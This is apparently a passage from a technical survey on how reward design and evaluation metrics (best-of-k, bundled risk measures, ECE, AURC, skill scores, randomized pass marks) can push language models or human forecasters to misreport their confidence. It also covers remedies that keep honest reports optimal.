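Best-of-k rewards also affect a different kind of confidence, the share of samples that give the same answer. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) argues that rewarding at least one success in k attempts prevents overconfidence, because the objective, 1 − (1 − q)^k, flattens as q, the chance that one attempt succeeds, rises. Suppose a model may answer only "yes" or "no" about an event to which it assigns a 70% probability. Answering "yes" every time maximizes average accuracy. To maximize the best-of-k reward, the model must instead answer "yes" with odds equal to the event's assigned odds raised to the power 1/(k − 1). It then answers "yes" 70% of the time with two samples but only 53% of the time with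 eight, which is underconfident.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the success rate q with ln q, which is equivalent to combining the best-of-k rewards for every k, with weights of 1/k. The best share of "yes" answers is then exactly 70%, because p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) is the expected log score of a report q, which is highest at q = p. The method was designed to solve hard problems more efficiently, but on uncertain questions it would also make agreement among samples an accurate measure of confidence. With a finite number of samples, it includes only the first terms of the sum, so the best share in this example is 72% with eight samples per question.

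### Confidence scores in bundles

RiskPO's bundles would make the risk measure depend on outcomes. RiskPO takes its two percentile levels from a running record of earlier batches, so they do not depend on how the current events turn out. If developers bundled Brier scores instead of right answers, the objective would apply a concave function to each bundle's total. Its slope would be steepest below the 20th percentile and zero above the 80th, so the model would hedge.

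If the questions are independent, the model's belief is 70% on each, and the lowest fifth of bundle scores count double, then the best report is the expected share of right answers after this reweighting of the bundles.

| Questions per bundle | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 67% |

Making the bundle four times as large halves the distortion under RiskPO. The same change cuts the distortion to a quarter when a smooth curve is applied to the average score, because the curve keeps its shape as the spread of the average shrinks, while RiskPO's percentiles move closer together. If all the answers in a bundle rest on one fact, the best report stays at 50% however many questions the bundle contains. Mixing easy and hard questions should weaken the hedging, because any single outcome then has less influence on where the bundle falls in the distribution.

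### What an experiment would have to vary

The most direct test would change only what the risk measure covers. Jiang and colleagues' update divides e^(β × reward) for each response by its average over the responses to the same prompt. Dividing by the average over the whole batch instead would extend the risk measure to outcomes. With the log score and β = 0.5, a model with a belief of 70% should then report 84% rather than 70%.

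A second comparison would vary β above and below its limit, which is 1 for the log score and 2 for the Brier score. The model's reports would need some variety at the start, since training can't reinforce a mixture the model never samples. Repeating the runs on the model's own answers, with questions split by how often its samples agree, would test the predicted difference between event forecasts and self-assessment. Testing best-of-k and bundled rewards would require runs with several values of k and several bundle sizes.

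Turtel and colleagues' setup would suit most of these runs. It leaves out the division by the spread and separates random noise from other errors. Risk-seeking over samples should increase the noise but leave the average forecast honest. Scoring only the average or median of many forecasts could hide this change, so the test must also score individual forecasts.

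## Calibration error, ranking quality and skill scores

Calibration and ranking are properties of a set of answers. A single answer marked 70% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, and it has no rank. The usual measures of calibration and ranking are not sums of per-question scores, so the proof that honest reports remain optimal when scores are summed does not apply to them.

### Expected calibration error

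To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten or twenty bins of equal width. The ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin, weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Some evaluators calculate calibration error using the midpoint of each bin instead of the average confidence in it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses the midpoint and describes both versions as common. With ten bins, the midpoint version gives an error of 0.05 to a model that always states 100% and is always right.

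Suppose a test has 100 independent questions drawn from a pool in which beliefs of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% are equally common. The table gives expected values. Ranking quality is the AUROC from earlier experiments, where 0.5 means no better than chance.

| Reports | ECE | Mean Brier score | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Always 50% | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
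| Always 55% | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The honest model has the highest calibration error. Each of its bins holds about ten answers, and the share of right answers among ten often differs from the true rate by ten percentage points or more. A model that always reports the base rate puts all 100 answers in one bin, where luck mostly averages out. Even a model that always reports 55%, which is miscalibrated, has a lower error than the honest model. With 10,000 questions, the gap is much smaller, with errors of 0.010 for honest reports and 0.004 for a constant 50%.

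Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that for every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never raises the error, whatever the outcomes. For ECE, this is because positive and negative gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel when bins merge.

The number of bins matters too. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of one image classifier. Increasing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 reversed the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality, although the forecasts were the same.

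ECE can also hide errors that cancel between topics. In the example from Manggala and colleagues, the model is overconfident on one group of questions and underconfident on the other, and ECE would approach zero on a large test of similar questions.

### Cancelling an earlier error

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can go further. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of fair coin flips, then events certain not to happen, then events certain to happen.

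Suppose a forecaster faces ten fair coin flips, ten events that are certain to happen and ten that are certain not to happen, and seven of the flips come up heads. An honest forecaster reports 50% for heads on every flip, so the 50% bin is off by 0.2. The other 20 forecasts are perfect, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 10/30 × 0.2, or 0.067. If the forecaster instead also reports 50% on four of the events that are certain not to happen, the 50% bin holds 14 forecasts and 7 successes, and the ECE falls to zero. The four false reports raise the average Brier loss from 0.083 to 0.117.

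A model that answers a whole test without feedback can't do this. One that forecasts daily and sees earlier questions resolve could.

### Calibration measures that keep honesty optimal

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) defines a set-level measure as truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimizes its expected value by reporting them. The paper also requires the measure to be complete, meaning that its average error approaches zero on long sequences when the forecasts are correct, and sound, meaning that the average error does not approach zero when they are wrong. Brier loss is truthful but not complete, because correct forecasts of a fair coin lose 0.25 on every flip, however long the sequence.

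| Measure | When the forecaster sees outcomes | Does honesty minimize it? |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | One by one | No. The honest total can grow in proportion to the number of events while a misreporter gets zero |
| Smooth calibration error | One by one | No. The honest total can grow with the square root of the number of events while a misreporter gets zero |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | One by one | Nearly. Honesty is within a constant factor of the best |
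| Averaged two-bin error | All at the end | Yes, if outcomes are independent |

Smooth calibration error replaces the bins with weights that change gradually with the report. Haghtalab and colleagues made it approximately truthful by computing it on random subsets of the events and averaging the results. A forecaster then doesn't know which past errors will count, so it gains little from cancelling them.

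When all outcomes arrive at the end, Hartline and colleagues found an exact solution. They add up report minus outcome in each bin, square the sum, and add the squares without dividing by the size of the bin. For independent outcomes, the expected total is

Σ over bins (sum of r − p)² + Σ over answers p(1 − p)

Honest reports make the first part zero. The second part is the same however the reports sort answers into bins, so a model gains nothing by pooling answers into fewer bins. The usual ECE does not square the sums, so the part of each sum due to chance grows only with the square root of the number of answers in the bin. One large bin therefore gives a lower total than several small ones.

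The averaged two-bin error splits answers into two bins at a boundary drawn at random between 0 and 1, and averages over the boundary. On the 100-question test, this error divided by the square of the number of answers is 0.0017 for honest reports and 0.0025 for a constant 50%. Using bins that hold equal numbers of answers also works.

The best reports depend heavily on whether the answers are independent. If two answers rest on one fact and the model is 70% confident in each, their errors add up when they share a bin, so the model can lower its error by putting them in different bins. Under the averaged two-bin error, the best reports are 96% for one answer and 44% for the other.

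A model that also chooses its answer could lower p(1 − p) by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, as it could under the Brier score alone. Lu and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty for wrong answers, much as RLCR does. Each answer then contributes 1 − p², which is lowest for the answer most likely to be right.

Gokul and colleagues prove that when outcomes arrive one by one, any complete and sound calibration measure must sometimes reward a misreport. Suppose n fair coin flips all come up tails and are followed by n events that are certain to happen. Continuing to report 50% for those events produces a perfectly calibrated record, while honestly reporting 100% leaves a large gap in the 50% bin. But this history has a probability of only 2⁻ⁿ. By subtracting an allowance for sampling error and adding a small multiple of the Brier loss, the researchers construct measures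 under which the expected gain from misreporting is almost as small.

### Measures that depend only on order

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the error rates among the most confident answer, the top two, and so on up to the whole set. A lower AURC is better, because it means fewer errors for a user who accepts only the most confident answers.

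Suppose a model gives five answers with beliefs of 95%, 85%, 70%, 60% and 40%. The first, second and fourth are right. The hedging and extremizing maps below are the two examples from the first section.

| Reports | Values | AUROC | AURC | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95, 85, 70, 60, 40 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Hedged | 77, 71, 62, 56, 44 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Extremized | 99.7, 97, 84, 69, 31 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
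| Divided by ten | 9.5, 8.5, 7, 6, 4 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Pooled | 100, 100, 100, 100, 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

Applying any strictly increasing map to the reported confidences leaves both ranking measures unchanged, even if the model then never reports more than 10% confidence. Only pooling, which creates ties, changes them. (The last AURC averages over the possible orders of the tied answers.) If outcomes are independent, ranking answers by belief gives the best expected value of either measure. Honest reports are therefore optimal, but so are any other reports that rank the answers the same way.

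Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, applied temperature scaling to a model trained only for correctness. The scaling narrowed the model's confidence to between 38% and 62% but did not change its ability to pick out reliable answers to medical questions.

AURC gives more weight than AUROC to mistakes among the most confident answers. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) compares two sets of four answers, listed from most to least confident. The order right, wrong, wrong, right has an AUROC of 0.5 and an AURC of 0.42. The order wrong, right, right, wrong has the same AUROC but an AURC of 0.58. AURC also depends on accuracy, because its last term is the error rate on the whole set. A more accurate model can therefore have a better (lower) AURC even if its confidence is less informative.

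Rodriguez and Rohrbach's main measure is coverage at a given risk, the largest share of answers a user can accept while keeping the error rate within a limit. Because the limit is a fixed threshold, a small change in accuracy can cause a large change in coverage. For example, a model might give its top confidence value to 40% of its answers, with the rest less reliable. Coverage at 5% risk is then at least 40% if 95% of those top answers are right, but zero if 94% are.

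In *ECUAS_n*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) regard AURC's insensitivity to over- and underconfidence as a major flaw. Their replacement also averages losses over many possible users, but each user accepts or rejects an answer by taking the stated confidence at face value. The result is a proper score, as it is when averaging over abstention cutoffs.

### Skill scores

A skill score compares a model with a simple baseline on the same questions:

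skill = 1 − (model's total Brier loss)/(baseline's total Brier loss)

A skill score of 0 means the forecasts are no better than the baseline, and 1 means they are perfect. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that forecasters can raise their expected skill score by misreporting, and that the gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. He called any such misreport, in either direction, hedging.

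The problem is that the divisor depends on the outcomes. Suppose the baseline always reports 20%. Its loss is 0.64 on an event that happens and 0.04 on one that does not, so the divisor is larger when an event happens, and the model's own errors count for less. By the marginal-value formula for curved rewards, the odds of the best report equal the odds of the belief times a ratio: the average of 1/divisor when the event happens, divided by its average when the event does not. The table assumes that every other event in the set has a 20% chance of happening.

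| Questions in the set | Best report for a belief of 20% | Best report for a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 10 | 13% | 58% |
| 100 | 19% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 19.9% | 69.9% |

All reports move toward the more common outcome. If that outcome is "no", a small shift lowers the report for a belief of 70%, which is hedging, and also lowers the report for a belief of 20%, which is extremizing. The effect hardly matters on a long test, but it does if a developer computes skill separately on many small sets and averages the results, because each set keeps its full distortion. Dividing by a number fixed in advance would remove the distortion.

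### Training on smoothed group accuracy

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trains a model to state a confidence that matches a blend of two numbers. One is whether its answer was right (1 or 0), and the other is the share of right answers among all its sampled responses to the question, which is less noisy. The reward is minus the absolute gap between the stated confidence and the blend.

This roughly matches a different meaning of confidence. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that one particular response is right from the model's overall success rate on a question. The two can differ widely, since a model may give a wrong response to a question it usually solves.

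The new method reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's average calibration error over five mathematics benchmarks from 0.435 before training to 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. The difference in accuracy was larger, at 60.8% for the new method and 56.5% for RLCR.

Tan and colleagues object that this reward is not proper, and the algebra shows they are right. The paper's own theorem assumes a strictly proper score, but the reward uses an absolute gap. The average absolute gap is smallest when the model reports the median of the target, whereas the average squared gap is smallest at the mean. Suppose the blend gives both numbers equal weight, and the model solves a question 70% of the time without knowing which attempts succeed. The target is 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. Since right answers are more common, the best report is 85%. If the model gives the same answer every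 time, the target is always 0% or 100%, and a model that thinks its answer is more than 50% likely to be right does best by reporting 100%.

The measured calibration error can't show whether this happened. A version that used only the correctness of each answer had an error of 0.138, although its best reports are 0% and 100%. A model that reported only 0% or 100% would have exactly this error if it misjudged 13.8% of its answers.

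### Training on the risk-coverage curve

Luo and colleagues pooled 1,536 responses to different questions and ranked them by confidence. Each right answer earned a weight that rises with its rank, and a wrong answer at the same rank lost that weight. On questions like those in training, their method, RLSR, improved AURC to 0.44, from 0.51 for RLCR. Among the most confident tenth of answers, accuracy was 66.0% for RLSR and 53.5% for RLCR. RLSR's calibration error was much worse, at 0.24 compared with 0.05 for RLCR.

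Tan and colleagues raise the same objection to this reward. The problem goes beyond AURC's insensitivity to the scale of the reports. If the model believes a response is correct with probability p, the expected reward is (2p − 1) times the weight of the response's rank. The model therefore does best by reporting the highest possible confidence whenever p is above 50% and the lowest whenever p is below 50%. Honest reports are among the best for the AURC of the whole set, but this reward counts only each response's own rank, not the effect of that rank on the other responses. Like other linear rewards, it leads the model to report the same confidence for different beliefs, which eventually destroys the ranking that the method is meant to improve.

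Luo and colleagues' models had not reached that point. On questions that three differently trained models all got right or all got wrong, RLSR's average confidence was 89% when right and 52% when wrong, compared with 45% and 39% for RLCR. But RLSR showed signs of exaggeration on a medical test, where it stated 100% confidence for 38 of 1,273 answers and 30 of those were right. The comparison with RLCR on that test is weak because RLCR's chosen cutoff accepted only 18 answers, of which 13 were right.

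Rodriguez and Rohrbach retrained with the RLSR reward and found the opposite ranking. RLSR's AURC was worse than RLCR's on mathematics (0.217 versus 0.193) and on factual questions (0.086 versus 0.061). Their factual questions were much easier, with accuracy near 87%, so neither study directly tests the other's result.

Their own method, CARE, finds the confidence cutoff that would keep the error rate in a batch within a given limit. It then rewards right answers above the cutoff and wrong answers below it, in proportion to their squared distance from the cutoff. It does this for seven limits, from 0% to 25%. Two further rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values.

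| Test questions | Coverage at 5% risk, RLCR | Coverage at 5% risk, CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, after training on mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Factual, after training on factual questions | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| Other subjects, after training on factual questions | 12.3% | 23.6% |

Earlier methods may have had poor coverage because their models reported too few distinct confidence values. RLCR's model used only a few round numbers, so a user could set only a few different cutoffs. Rodriguez and Rohrbach instead blame rewards that push confidence toward 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones. A single update does push confidence that way, but under a proper score the average push is toward the model's belief.

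CARE's cutoff reward is improper on its own, in the same way as RLSR's, and adding a Brier term of equal weight only partly corrects this. With a single cutoff at 80% and no rewards for variety, a model that is 70% confident maximizes its expected reward by reporting 73%, and one that is 90% confident does so by reporting 100%. The rewards for variety counteract this pooling. Removing the one that spreads reports over the scale lowered coverage on mathematics from 42.4% to 20.1%, while removing the Brier term lowered it to 40.3%.

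Rodriguez and Rohrbach accept that CARE's numbers are not probabilities, and they fit a strictly increasing correction using 500 or 1,000 training examples. When they applied the same kind of correction to every method, CARE had the lowest Brier loss or tied for the lowest in every setting, though RLCR had a lower calibration error on questions like those in training.

### What published evaluations would miss

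According to Estienne and colleagues, papers usually report accuracy and a separate measure of confidence, such as AUROC, ECE, the Brier loss or the log loss, and AURC is also widely used. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports accuracy, ECE, AUROC and two summaries of the trade-off between risk and coverage. ConfidenceBench ranks models by a mean score, and ForecastBench ranks them by an index based on the mean Brier loss.

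| Published measure | Distortion it can miss |
|---|---|
| ECE | Pooling at the base rate, which it rewards |
| Positive calibration error (only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy) | Any underconfidence, including reporting 0% every time |
| AUROC, AURC, coverage at a given risk | Hedging or extremizing that keeps the order |
| Mean Brier or log score | None on a long enough test, but the number alone does not identify the distortion |

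*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports positive calibration error alongside ECE and AUROC. Reporting both ECE and AUROC reveals most of what either would miss alone, since pooling lowers AUROC and the other distortions raise ECE. On short tests, though, chance can hide a distortion. For example, a benchmark made from one year's two AIME competitions has 30 questions. If the questions were independent and spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly honest model would have an expected ECE of about 0.19.

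## Ways to prevent or undo the distortion

A developer who controls the whole objective can usually prevent the distortion by removing the nonlinear step, for example by training on the average score without dividing by the group's spread. This step can't always be removed. A certification test for models ends in a pass or a fail, a contest may have only one prize, and human forecasters have their own attitudes to risk. Randomizing the reward can keep honest reports optimal in these cases, even if nobody knows the exact form of the nonlinearity.

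### Rewarding one question drawn at random

Suppose a model answers n questions, and the developer draws one of them at random and rewards only its score. The expected reward is the average score, so honest reports are optimal. If a curve F acts on the reward, the expected reward is

(1/n)(E[F(S₁)] + E[F(S₂)] + … + E[F(Sₙ)])

Each report still appears in only one term, even if the outcomes are related, so the questions no longer interact. In the earlier example of a storm and four flights, the best report for the storm falls from 66% to 55%, the same as when the storm is the only question. The curve still affects the drawn question, so the best report remains below the belief of 60%.

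Scoring one randomly drawn question can even make the distortion worse. When an exponential curve with θ = 1 is applied to the average of 100 independent log scores, the best report for a belief of 90% is 89.8%. When the same curve is applied to one randomly drawn score, the best report is 75%, because the curve acts on the full gap between the scores for a right and a wrong answer.

Experimental economists often have people make several choices and pay them for one selected at random. Healy, Azrieli and Chambers, in *Incentives in Experiments*, prove that this is essentially the only payment rule that works if the only assumption is that people never choose a dominated gamble. Paying for every choice also requires that the best choice on each question be part of the best combination, a condition that the storm example violates.

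### Fixed prizes and random pass marks

A reward with only two possible values removes the effect of the curve as well. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and pay a fixed prize if the forecaster's Brier loss is below it. The forecaster therefore wins with probability equal to the Brier score. If F(1) is the value of the prize and F(0) the value of getting nothing, the expected reward is

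F(0) + [F(1) − F(0)] × expected Brier score

The curve can only shift and stretch the expected score, so honest reports are optimal whatever the curve's shape, as long as the forecaster prefers winning to losing. Sandroni and Shmaya apply the same principle to Prelec's "truth serum", which rewards opinions on questions that can't be settled with data.

The same idea repairs a pass mark. Let A be the average score on a test, on a scale from 0 to 1, and draw the mark M uniformly from that scale. Then

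chance of passing = E[P(M ≤ A)] = E[A]

The proof doesn't assume anything about how the questions are related. With a fixed mark of 0.15 on the mean Brier loss, models with beliefs of 90%, 75% and 70% all do best by reporting 81.6%. With a mark drawn uniformly at random, each does best by reporting its actual belief, and they pass 91%, 81% and 79% of the time, respectively. The log score needs clipping and rescaling first, because the proof requires a bounded score.

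The drawback is that those pass rates hardly separate good models from mediocre ones. Narrowing the range of the mark helps. If M is uniform between 0.7 and 1, and the test has 100 independent questions, the three models pass about 70%, 38% and 30% of the time. Their average scores almost never leave that range, so honest reports remain nearly optimal. A narrower range would be a mistake on a single question. With marks between 0.75 and 1, a wrong answer reported with at least 50% confidence never passes, so raising confidence above 50% brings no further penalty and the best report is 100%.

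Using one draw for the whole set also matters. If a developer instead holds a separate lottery for each question, adds up the prizes and applies an exponential curve with θ = 1 to the total, honest reports are still best when the questions are independent. But if two answers depend on the same fact and the model is 70% confident in each, its best report for each is 63%.

Fixed prizes slow a language model's learning. If the model's belief is 80%, reporting 80% instead of 70% raises its expected Brier score by only 0.01. This average advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 260 questions when the model is trained on the scores themselves, but after about 8,000 when each report gets a separate prize draw. Fixed prizes also don't fully correct the distortion caused by dividing by the group's spread. In large groups, a model with a belief of 70% would drift toward reporting about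 90%, compared with 100% when trained on the scores themselves.

### Do people report honestly when the prize is fixed?

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested Hossain and Okui's rule on undergraduates. They told each participant the probability that a hidden urn was red, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report it. Participants could win $8, and everyone read that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. Each version of the experiment had about 60 participants and revealed different information about the payoffs.

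| What participants saw | Misreports, all probabilities | Misreports, except at 50% | Reports moved toward 50%, except at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning under each outcome | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No payoff numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

The payoff numbers caused most of the hedging. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%. Some participants wrote that they had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whatever happened. The calculator helped, which suggests that participants hedged partly because they had trouble combining the two chances. Measured risk attitudes did not predict who hedged.

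In another version, participants saw no payoff numbers in advance but learned after each round what chance their report had earned. Misreports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Leaving out the 50% cases, reports shifted toward the nearer extreme rose from 15% to 28%, while those shifted toward the center rose from 3% to 9%. These figures seem to conflict with Danz and colleagues' own description of the change as growing bias toward the center. Participants may have shifted toward the extremes because exaggerating earned a higher chance whenever the likelier urn came up, which was most of the time.

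Hedged reports can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on competition that had found men more overconfident than women. The gap reappeared only when participants saw no payoff numbers.

Other evidence on fixed prizes is more favorable. In Hossain and Okui's experiment, people's reports were closer to the true probability under their rule than when people were paid a quadratic score directly. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, also found that lottery payments made people behave as if the curve were straight. Both findings are compatible with that of Danz and colleagues, since a rule can reduce hedging without ending it. The *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the center bias by reanalyzing the original data, which checks the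 calculations but not whether new participants would behave the same way. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that such rules do not always produce better data online than simply asking people.

Little of the human hedging should carry over to a model's training. Policy-gradient updates average the rewards, which favors the honest report, and they don't require the model to interpret a payoff table or combine two probabilities. The weak incentive does carry over, because a misreport of ten points lowers the expected score by the same 0.01 for a model as for a person. A model given the scoring rule in its prompt is closer to the participants' position, and the tests with stated abstention cutoffs showed that models often respond poorly to such instructions. The bias also matters if developers train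 a model on probabilities collected from people, because the model would then learn the hedged numbers.

### Adjusting the score to a known curve

If the designer knows the curve, a fixed payment can be enough. Winkler proposed in 1969 that a proper score be passed through the inverse of the curve, so that the two cancel. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* gives an example with the log score and a forecaster who values money logarithmically. The inverse of the logarithm is the exponential, so the adjusted payment is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This is the straight-line payment from the first section, but for this forecaster it makes honesty optimal.

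Liu and Saona describe every score that works for an exponential curve with risk parameter θ. The forecaster wants the lowest expected value of e^(−θS), where S is the score. For any given report, this expected value is a straight line when plotted against the belief. Honesty is optimal if the line for each report r is the lowest one at the belief r, which means that all the lines touch a concave function G from above. With x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if not, the score must be

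S(r, x) = −(1/θ) ln[G(r) + g(r)(x − r)]

where G is positive and g(r) is its slope at r. They prove a matching result for any finite number of outcomes.

Choosing G(r) = e^(−θ) + (1 − e^(−θ))r(1 − r) gives an adjusted Brier score that still runs from 0 to 1. The table uses θ = 1.

| Report | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Adjusted, right | Adjusted, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
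| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

The adjustment works mainly by lowering the guaranteed score for reporting 50%. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would report 64% under the ordinary Brier score and 70% under the adjusted one. But adjusting for the wrong curve creates its own distortion. If this forecaster actually maximizes the expected score, they would report 83% under the adjusted rule.

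With many independent questions, a developer can add up the adjusted scores, because the exponential curve splits into a separate factor for each question. But if two answers each have a 70% chance of being right and depend on the same fact, the best report is again 63%, as with separate lotteries. Applying the curve's inverse once to the average score of the whole set avoids this problem, though if the developer chose the curve, this amounts to removing it.

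The inverse also cannot correct a forecaster who misweights probabilities. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that such a forecaster reports the distorted weights. One standard formula for how people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones turns a belief of 90% into a report of 70% when its parameter is 0.6. Someone who knows the weighting function can recover the belief from the report.

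A designer who doesn't know θ might look for a scoring rule that keeps honesty optimal at every positive θ. Liu and Saona prove that, apart from reports of exactly 0% or 100%, any such rule either ignores the report or gives one fixed score when the outcome reported as likelier occurs and a lower one when it doesn't. The proof starts with very large θ, where a forecaster is so cautious that only the lower of a report's two possible scores matters, so every report must have the same lower score. If two reports give that lower score for the same outcome, their higher scores must match too, or everyone would choose the report with the larger one. That leaves at most two pairs of scores, one for each side of 50%.

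This is why the remedies for an unknown curve rely on chance. Liu and Saona cite Lambert (2011), who found the same limit for much broader classes of preferences when payments depend only on the report and the outcome. Randomizing over fixed prizes removes the limit.

### Correcting the reports afterwards

Another approach leaves the reward unchanged, estimates the distortion map from beliefs to reports, and then inverts it. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, did this for each of 21 participants. The participants first reported probabilities for a quadratic score. They then chose among 21 gambles at each of nine known probabilities, from 10% to 90%. The gambles had the same payoffs as reports of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on, so each choice showed what the person would report at that belief. Sonnemans and Offerman joined the nine points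 with straight lines and used the resulting map to infer beliefs from the original reports. For one participant, a report of 70% gave an estimated belief of 65%.

The corrections were small, averaging 3.6 percentage points, and they almost canceled out across participants. Sonnemans and Offerman had to drop three people whose maps from belief to report decreased in places, because one report could then match several separate beliefs. Where a map was flat, they used the middle of the flat stretch. For example, if a participant reported 100% for every belief from 90% upward, they corrected each 100% report to 95%, regardless of which of those beliefs the participant held.

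Flat stretches are a bigger problem around 50%. *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2015) describes a 2009 experiment by Offerman and others in which 93 people reported 50% in 15.3% of cases, although only 5% of the true probabilities were 50%. The correction worked for the other reports but could not separate the different beliefs behind the reports of 50%.

Offerman and Palley attribute the excess of 50% reports to loss aversion. A report of 50% pays the same whatever the outcome, while any other report risks a payment below what the person expected. They reduced the losses in the payment table by a factor based on earlier estimates for the general population. This eliminated the excess, and fitting the factor to each person did no better.

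Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker proposed adding a constant to the payment for one outcome, so that it always pays more than the other, even at a report of 50%, where the two payments would otherwise be equal. The bonus for a right answer in RLCR's reward has a similar effect under conditional value at risk. At α = 0.5, the plain Brier score leads to a report of 50% for every belief between 25% and 75%. With the bonus, a belief of 60% leads to a report of 20% and a belief of 70% to a report of 40%, so a reader who knows α can tell the two beliefs apart. However, all beliefs of 50% and below now lead to a report of 0%.

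For language models, developers usually fit the correction to questions with known answers. Temperature scaling can exactly reverse the effect of an exponential curve on log scores. For the Brier score, the exact correction multiplies the odds of the report r by e^(θ(2r − 1)), which no single temperature can match. At θ = 1, the temperature that recovers a belief of 90% turns a belief of 99% into 99.4%, which understates the chance of an error by almost half.

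A correction fitted to outcomes also shows how often the model's answers are right, which is slightly different from what the model believes. If the model's hedging happens to cancel its overconfidence, the correction leaves its reports unchanged even though they don't match its beliefs. Such a correction is enough for a reader who only wants to know the model's accuracy. Someone studying its beliefs would need a test like Sonnemans and Offerman's, with questions whose probabilities the model knows, and would have to assume that the model distorts its other reports in the same way.

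A correction can move reports further from the model's beliefs when the map between beliefs and reports depends on the question set. In the earlier test, half the beliefs are 95% and half are 75%. With a pass mark of 0.15 on the mean Brier loss, the best reports are 91% and 68%, so a developer would learn to raise them to 95% and 75%. If the pass mark then tightens to 0.10, the model reports 79% for its belief of 75%. The old correction, interpolated between its two points, raises that report to 85%, which is further from the belief than the uncorrected 79%.

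Related questions cause the same problem. Squaring the reported odds is the right correction for independent questions under a summed log score with θ = 1. But if ten answers, each with a 90% chance of being correct, all depend on the same fact, the best report for each is 55%, and squaring the odds raises it only to 60%.

### Scoring only the best question

Some nonlinear aggregates also keep honest reports optimal. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) studies a rule that scores only the question on which the forecaster expects to do best, with each expected score calculated from the forecaster's own reports. With Brier scores and reports of 60% and 95%, the expected scores are 0.76 and 0.95, so only the second question is scored.

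A forecaster can't raise its expected score by misreporting. Whatever it reports, the rule scores one question, and the expected score on that question is highest when the report on it is honest. If all the reports are honest, the rule scores the question where this maximum is highest. Scoring the worst question led the forecaster to hedge because that rule chose the question after the outcomes were known, whereas this rule chooses it from the reports alone.

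The rule is proper but not strictly proper. In the example, any report between 5% and 95% on the first question would leave the second question as the one that counts. Adding a small share of the ordinary average makes honest reports strictly best on every question.

Such a rule is meant to reward effort. Li and colleagues developed it for students who grade each other's work. Suppose a submission has n criteria, each met with probability 50%, and reading it carefully reveals the truth about each criterion with probability 1/n. A forecast scores 1 if it falls on the correct side of 50% and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows how much reading raises the expected score.

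| Criteria | Average over all criteria | Best criterion only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.32 |

When scores are averaged, the reward for reading shrinks as the list of criteria grows, because the reader stays uncertain about most of them. Under the best-question rule, learning about one criterion is enough for reading to be rewarded. Li and colleagues prove that, with suitable scores for the separate questions, this rule always provides at least an eighth of the strongest incentive that any bounded proper score could give. The designer needs to know only the average mark on each criterion. Checking one criterion at random gives the same weak incentive as averaging, so it keeps reports honest but does little to encourage effort.

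Extra incentives for effort may not always matter in practice. Sonnemans and Offerman let students draw up to 20 samples before estimating how much of a wheel was blue. Students paid a flat fee drew about as many samples as those paid by a quadratic score, and their estimates were about as good.

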